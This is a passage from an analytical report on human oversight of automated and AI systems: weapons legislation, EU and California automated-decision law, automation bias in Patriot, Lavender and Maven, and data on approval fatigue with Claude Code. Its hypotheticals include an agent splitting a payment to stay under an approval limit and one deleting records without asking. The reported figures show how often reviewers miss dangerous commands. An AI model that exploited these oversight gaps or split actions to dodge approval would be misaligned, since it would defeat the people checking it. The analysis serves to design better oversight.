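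Congress has so far responded mainly by requiring reports. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Department must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days whenever it waives the directive, and give its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Department need not send an update if a waiver runs longer than expected. A separate law requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress can learn something from these notices and reports about which weapons the Department approves, but much less about whether a commander exercised enough judgment in a particular attack.

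### The Senate text and the HALO Act

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from internal policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it also specifies what the weapons must have:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way for people to intervene or terminate;
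- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

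The draft would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), but NOTUS notes that the draft does not specify what such judgment would look like. The draft would mainly help by providing evidence. A record of why the weapon chose a target lets an investigator compare what the commander knew with what the weapon did, rather than rely almost entirely on the commander's own account.

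Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, goes further on accountability for attacks. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets. The Secretary of Defense would have to ensure that a designated commander is identified as accountable for each "engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target. Records would have to include that commander's identity and the operators' actions, in enough detail to review compliance later.

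The bill also contains some fixed rules. A weapon could not widen its own targets, area or time limits without explicit human authorisation. If an unmanned weapon lost communications, it could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. An investigator can apply this second rule by checking whether the operator had selected the target, without having to decide what is appropriate.

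Other parts of the HALO Act are less definite than they look. The commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which is another standard. The phrase "class of engagements" would allow one designation to cover many attacks. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative command over the weapon, which, read literally, could mean a general far from the scene who knows little about any one attack. The bill would make it easy to identify the accountable officer, but that officer may not have been in a position to decide.

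A House bill has a similar weakness in its main clause. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means the military could comply through oversight alone, without ever requiring approval. A second clause sets a firm requirement that, for five years after enactment, commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence is exempt. The time limit addresses Rounds's worry about outdated policy, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest a limit of one or two years if Congress chooses detailed requirements.

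Neither the Senate provisions nor the HALO Act had become law by early December 2026. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its defence bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service. The House committee's less detailed version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a compromise text of the whole defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Smith (2026) in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate had referred the HALO Act, a separate bill, to its Armed Services Committee in June.

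### Human control of nuclear launch

The clearest fixed rule in military policy covers nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A White House framework of October 2024, which DiNapoli quotes, prohibited federal agencies from using AI with the intent to remove that human. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no treaty and no way to check compliance.

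A rule suits this decision because very few people are entitled to make it, everyone can recognise it, and an error could kill millions. A rule suits the time available less well, since a president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide. Governments accept the risk of a slow answer because a mistaken launch would be worse.

The statements differ in how much they cover. The American policies of 2022 and 2024 extend to actions that inform the president's decision, which would include at least some analysis of warning data. The US-China statement covers only the decision. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. A president could therefore comply with the narrower versions while relying entirely on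 a machine's interpretation of the radar. The rule requires a person to decide, but how good the decision is depends on what that person is shown and has time to question.

### Human checks in civilian law

The EU's AI Act contains one strict numerical rule, in Article 14(5), for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Article 12, the system's logs must identify those people. The rule does not cover systems that only check that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan at an office door.

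The requirement for two people also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may need to act on a match within minutes, so the exception has a practical basis, but it allows governments to drop the second check where a false match can lead to arrest or detention. The ordinary oversight duties still apply.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

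The EU's Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely" in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. The loophole was that a company could put an employee at the end of an automated process and call the decision human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she sought access to the data behind the score, the agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application.

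The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the article would not cover the agency, and the lender, which it did cover, could not explain the score. Under this judgment, the main question is what determined the outcome, regardless of who formally made the decision. By the same reasoning, a ranking of job applicants might count as the decision if the employer nearly always follows it.

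California chose a narrower rule for health insurance. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide what is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. This requirement makes a decision signed without such review easier to challenge, although the law sets no minimum review time.

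In newer laws, legislators try to define what the human must contribute. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The Act also relaxed earlier UK restrictions on automated decisions, so many significant decisions may now be fully automated if people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

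California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, in effect since January 2026, are more concrete. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

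A recruiter who sees only a score would fail the second condition if the CV contained relevant information. These definitions improve on "human in the loop", but they bring a standard back into the rule, because even if the law requires a person for every decision, somebody must still judge whether that person's analysis was adequate.

### Which form suits which act?

Fixed approval works best for acts that are rare, serious, easy to identify and slow enough to check. If the act is common, approvers get tired or the organisation needs many more of them. If it is minor, the delay may do more harm than the errors that approval prevents. If nobody can tell when the act is occurring, nobody will ask for approval. If there is no time to check, the approver can only sign off without reviewing the act.

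Few acts meet all four conditions. It is reasonable to judge rarity relative to the number of qualified people available. Decisions about medical necessity, for example, are common, but their consequences can justify paying for enough clinicians.

A standard of good judgment instead requires someone to record what the system did and what its supervisor knew at the time. A reviewer who does not report to that supervisor must then read the record and be able to impose consequences. Otherwise, the organisation decides for itself whether its judgment was good. The Senate draft would provide for some of the records and part of the review. A company can arrange something similar by sending an AI agent's logs to an internal auditor, though an outside regulator would be harder to influence.

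Consider an AI agent that works for a medium-sized company and can use its email, files, payment system and recruitment software. Five of its possible acts sort as follows:

| Act | Rare? | Grave? | Easy to identify? | Time to check? | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice to a new bank account | Fairly | Often | Yes | Yes | Approval each time |
| Permanently deleting customer records in bulk | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the database | Yes | Approval each time |
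| Answering routine customer emails | No | Seldom | Yes | Little | Standard, with logs and sampling |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Yes | Yes | Often not | Usually | Approval for marked files; standard for the rest |
| Rejecting job applicants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough staff | A person makes each decision |

The payment rule is easy to automate because software can check whether the company has paid an account before. A rule based only on the amount would be weaker. If the limit were €5,000, the agent could pay a €9,000 invoice in two parts, perhaps only because the larger payment failed and the smaller ones went through. Splitting the invoice doesn't avoid a rule that requires approval for every new account, and a limit on the weekly total would help with existing accounts.

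A company that requires human approval for bulk deletions should enforce it in the database, which can block the command until an authorised employee confirms it. If the safeguard instead relies on the agent to recognise a deletion and ask permission, it fails if the agent runs a clean-up script without recognising that the script erases records.

Requiring human approval for each email works poorly when the emails are routine. An employee who had to approve 300 replies a day would have little attention left for the few that need careful review. The company can instead set a standard, such as answering accurately and not promising refunds outside its policy, and have a supervisor read every complaint and a random sample of replies. The supervisor also needs the power to narrow the agent's permissions when the sample contains errors.

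Confidential information is harder to protect with an approval rule because an email that leaks it may look like any other. The company can require approval before the agent attaches a file from a restricted folder, but the agent could also reveal the file's contents in its own words, and a rule cannot list every sentence that would do so. The agent would need instructions about what to protect, and a reviewer would need to read its outgoing messages. The reviewer will usually find a leak only after it has happened, so the company has good reason not to give the agent access to the most sensitive files.

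Rejecting job applicants is both common and serious, so the test doesn't clearly settle how to handle it. A carelessly written rule would let a recruiter approve 385 rejections with one click, which wouldn't show the employer whether they were justified. It would be better for the agent to organise the applications and for recruiters to read the relevant material and make each decision. If the employer cannot spare the staff, it should treat the rejections as automated, comply with the law on automated decisions, and give applicants a way to reach someone who can reverse a rejection.

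## When does a human in the loop become a formality?

Human oversight tends to become nominal gradually, as capable people spend months supervising a system that is nearly always right. A recruiter may end up approving 385 rejections with one click, though few organisations plan for this.

### How careful review wears down

Suppose a company assigns an employee to approve its AI agent's actions. In her first week she reads every request. Almost all are harmless, so checking rarely changes her decision, and each harmless request gives her a little less reason to check the next one.

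This effect is stronger with better systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments on automation bias, which found that people over-relied on automation significantly more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Rare problems are also harder to notice, even for people who are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

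Checking also takes time, and colleagues notice when their requests are stuck in the employee's queue, but nobody notices the harm she prevented. Approving takes one click, but to reject an action she has to work out what is wrong with it, explain this to the colleague who wanted it, and risk being mistaken. If she is unsure and approves, she can later point out that the system recommended the action.

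Meanwhile, her own skill fades. The more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she must take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, arguing that long use of AI systems weakens the attention and judgment people need to oversee them.

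A reviewer in this state may act on a wrong recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert, which they call an error of omission. Requiring her approval addresses only errors of commission, because she cannot reject an action the agent never submits to her.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members.

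The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, Greenwich time. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of a British inquiry, the crew followed the rules of engagement. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

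The inquiry also found causes that had little to do with the battery crew's attitude. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. A more sceptical battery crew might have held fire, but this one had little information to contradict the computer.

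*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes a safeguard that commanders then added. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that a person could take a second look before the system fired. When radar interference later produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare for a possible shot, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no enemy missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18. The safeguard required human approval, but the officer who gave it did not know, or had forgotten, that his order would let the system fire.

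The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. The Board found that Patriot, a largely automatic system whose operators were trained to trust its software, was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. With so many flights, even a very low error rate could produce a few deadly mistakes. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit allied aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

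According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley reports that the Army came to accept that the system could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests, crews made similar errors when events departed from the script. Hawley writes that officials were confident of meeting the requirement for "positive human control" even when that control meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console.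 In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice.

Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, summarises a study of 28 air defence systems she did with Tom Watts. They argue that decades of developing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations and set a poor precedent for what counts as control. That precedent could be widely influential, since Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), an article about the same study, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. Bode and Watts concentrated on well-known failures, so their study is better evidence of how control erodes than of how often it does.

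More distrust of automated systems would not have prevented every such disaster. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### The dispute over Lavender

A prominent recent allegation of nominal oversight in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that searched records for suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to their report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found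 that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people marked by mistake, and checking each target's sex would leave nearly all the men among them on the list.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They believe Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

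The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and outsiders cannot settle that from published accounts. Officers who rush their checks may do better with more time and training. But if commanders have decided to accept a certain error rate, officers who approve doubtful targets are following policy, and training them to be more sceptical will not help much unless the policy changes.

### What the experiments measured

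*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features, practised five times with feedback, and then completed ten rounds. In each round, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

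Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate how well they understand it. People who had done well in practice also changed their answers less often. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

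In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, this time counting errors, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. In just the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

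This evidence for military training is encouraging but doesn't prove that the training works, since cadets differ from civilians in other ways and took the test three years later. Training also did not seem to make cadets better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues classed about 45% of the rounds in each group as rejections of correct advice, although they acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

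An experiment on mammograms came closer than a ten-round survey to reproducing months of uneventful supervision, because it first gave participants a reason to trust the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than anyone would accept in a real product, but the study shows that expertise gives only partial protection.

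In a randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee MRI scans for torn ligaments, Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this result to show how hard it is to verify the oversight that the EU AI Act requires. A regulator can confirm that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot easily tell whether that person would catch an error. The 45.5% is a share of errors, not of diagnoses, so the clinicians may have made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it.

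Ben Green had raised the general problem a few years earlier in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies therefore give false reassurance and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which Bauer describes, adopt part of this reasoning. Under the draft, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer who is unable to overturn its output.

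### Approval fatigue with AI agents

AI agents make the problem worse because they can ask for permission dozens of times a day. Claude Code, for example, is an Anthropic agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

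Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off, and 62% of users had at some point turned approvals off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Users were still formally in charge of the agent, but many had chosen not to exercise that control.

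Anthropic also tested reviewers directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Review weakened as a session went on, with testers rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

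An automated classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify letting the classifier replace most individual approvals by default. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and testers may care less about a practice environment than about their own files. The article also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Even so, 13.6% is so low that people would have to be far more careful in real work for manual approval to be a strong safeguard.

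Interviews with programmers help explain the figures. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the authors' own company, Microsoft. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They set limits in advance, planned with the AI agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they found its code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests this way saves a lot of time but misses errors the tests do not cover.

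### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones lets one through. If repetition dulls the reviewer's attention and the catch rate falls to 30%, seven get through.

Careful review also has drawbacks. Suppose the careful reviewer spends two minutes on each action and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones, while the habituated reviewer spends five seconds and wrongly stops 1%. Suppose also that each false alarm takes ten minutes to sort out.

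| | Careful reviewer | Habituated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through | 1 | 7 |
| Harmless actions stopped | About 50 | About 10 |
| Share of actions approved | 94% | 99% |
| Time spent reviewing | 33 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Time spent on false alarms | 8 hours | 1.7 hours |

The careful reviewer spends about 39 extra hours to prevent six more harmful actions, or about six and a half hours for each. That time is well spent if the action would delete a company's customer records, but not if it would send a colleague the wrong version of a document.

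About 50 of the careful reviewer's 59 interventions are false alarms. Colleagues will probably complain about the delays, and the reviewer may respond by approving more. A careful reviewer can thus become a habituated one even if nobody tells them to lower their standards.

The approval rates are a poor measure of review quality. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these actions, about the same share as the habituated one. Anthropic's 97% figure alone is therefore weak evidence of careless review, and its test with dangerous commands is much stronger evidence.

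### Which remedies work?

The most promising remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and select more carefully which actions need them. Suppose a filter selects 100 of the 1,000 actions for review, including eight of the ten harmful ones. The careful reviewer could check these in about four hours, including false alarms, and would catch about seven of the eight. That is more than twice as many as the habituated reviewer catches in three hours. But the other two harmful actions would never reach the reviewer, so the company has to test the filter as rigorously as it tests the reviewer.

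Some of Anthropic's data supports this approach. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. People seem to engage more when they have a real decision to make, although many may have rejected plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and the agent may depart from it.

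Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and Anthropic's experiment used the same principle. A company could plant one harmless imitation of a dangerous action among every few hundred requests and record how many its reviewers catch. Planted cases also make problems less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. But reviewers may learn to recognise only the kinds of case the company plants. Patriot crews still made errors in unfamiliar situations after the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to their training.

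A second reviewer helps only if the two tend to miss different things. Two habituated reviewers who each catch 30% of harmful actions would together catch 51% if their errors were independent. They would catch fewer if both relied on the same misleading summary, or if the second became less careful after seeing the first one's approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as on the full set, which suggests how much errors can overlap. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, a rule that is at least meant to keep the reviewers independent.

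Organisations could also require reasons for agreeing, so that approval takes as much effort as rejection, but reviewers may paste the same sentence each time. Having them record their own judgment before they see the system's may work better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did, but participants liked them least. An employer could reasonably use them for hiring decisions or medical diagnoses, but not for every command an agent runs.

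The case for publishing override rates, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is weaker. As the worked example shows, a low rate can mean either a good system or an inattentive reviewer. If regulators set a minimum rate, reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless actions. An employer that never departs from an automated ranking should still have to explain why, and the EU's Court of Justice gave weight to a similar pattern in the SCHUFA case on credit scores. Override rates would be more informative if companies also published the share of planted cases that reviewers caught and the share of overrides that proved correct.

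All these remedies assume that the reviewer understands the task. Hawley recommends training operators on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers to protect their attention and giving them work that preserves their skills. The Patriot experience suggests a limit to rotation, since operators who change jobs too soon never become experts. Rotating people between reviewing and doing the same kind of work themselves would be better.

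### The case for imperfect reviewers

A reviewer who misses most problems may still be worth having. The habituated reviewer in the example stops three harmful actions in about three hours, which is worth the time if any of them would have caused serious damage. Anthropic's testers, who performed much worse, still caught six dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

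This argument is sound if the organisation would use the system in the same way without the reviewer, but often it would not. Suppose a company would let the agent take only 300 actions unsupervised, of which about three would be harmful, but allows all 1,000 because someone approves them. About ten of the 1,000 would be harmful, and a habituated reviewer who catches 30% of those lets seven through. The company then suffers more than twice as much harm as it would have with no reviewer and a smaller role for the agent.

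## What happens to oversight when machines work faster than people?

Machines can outpace their supervisors in two ways. A single decision may leave a person no time to think, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. Or no single decision may be that urgent, but there are too many for the staff to examine, as with a list of a thousand bombing targets or a day's work by a company's AI agents. Hiring more reviewers can solve only the second problem.

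### Missiles that arrive within seconds

Some anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are roughly 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at the speed of sound covers that distance in a little over 70 seconds, and one travelling three times as fast needs about 25. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, make sure it is not a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and fire it early enough to hit the missile. If eight missiles arrive together, the crew has to do this for all eight in the same time.

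Armed forces therefore let some defensive weapons fire automatically while an operator watches. Besides the need for speed, they do this because few civilian objects behave like a missile heading for a warship, the weapon acts only near what it protects, and hesitation could kill the crew.

The Department of Defense applies similar reasoning in Directive 3000.09. A supervised weapon of this kind avoids the special senior-level review only if it defends a base with personnel or a craft with people on board, provides local defence against urgent or massed attacks, and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. A separate exemption covers weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, even if the attack is not urgent and no crew is at risk. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary approval, and officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies, both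 before formal development and before fielding.

People use most of their judgment about these weapons when they decide whether to switch them on. Before doing so, a captain can consider which friendly aircraft are due, whether airliners cross the area and what mistakes the weapon is known to make. That decision can be out of date within minutes if an airliner changes course, so somebody has to keep watching the conditions as well as the weapon.

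The power to switch a system off protects better against repeated errors than against the first one. An operator who needs ten seconds to recognise a mistake cannot prevent a shot the weapon fires after three seconds, but can prevent the next one. Commanders had more than a week between the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to change how the batteries worked, but the safeguard they chose failed.

Some civilian software is under the same time pressure. A bank has about a second to decide whether to block a suspicious card payment, and security software may have to cut an infected computer off from a network before the infection spreads. Automatic action is easier to justify in these cases than on a warship because mistakes are easier to reverse, for example by unblocking the card.

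### Maven and the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, creates the other kind of pressure. Officers decide what to strike, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can list possible targets by type, rank them, and suggest which unit should attack and with what munitions. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the system. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

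The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, according to the White House. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

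Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence behind each target and that mistakes will follow. He also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found satellite images showing that walls and separate entrances had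 separated the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. An American official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary assessment had also found the United States at fault. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Most of what is known about what went wrong inside the military therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

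Those officials described several failures. US databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is not clear why. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

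The military had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. Teams that work to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% across the Department, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

Other officials put less weight on the technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that staff had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting software displayed such alerts. These accounts are mostly compatible. People can fail to update a record, software can pass it on, and other people can then trust the result because it came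 from the software.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. A person familiar with the work said the company has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The Pentagon says only that the incident is still under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months.

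It is unclear whether extra time would have helped much. Semafor points out that reviewers who saw only the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Slower targeting failed in the same way in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had misidentified the building, and the databases officers used to check the target did not show that the embassy had moved there. A longer review prevents this kind of error only if the reviewer uses the time to find new evidence.

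Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks it is most important to check the results of an operation afterwards. But a military that carries out more than 1,000 strikes a day and waits a week for its first assessment may repeat the same mistake many times.

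### How many reviewers does it take?

A simple formula gives the number of people who must be reviewing at any moment:

reviewers on duty = decisions per hour × hours per review

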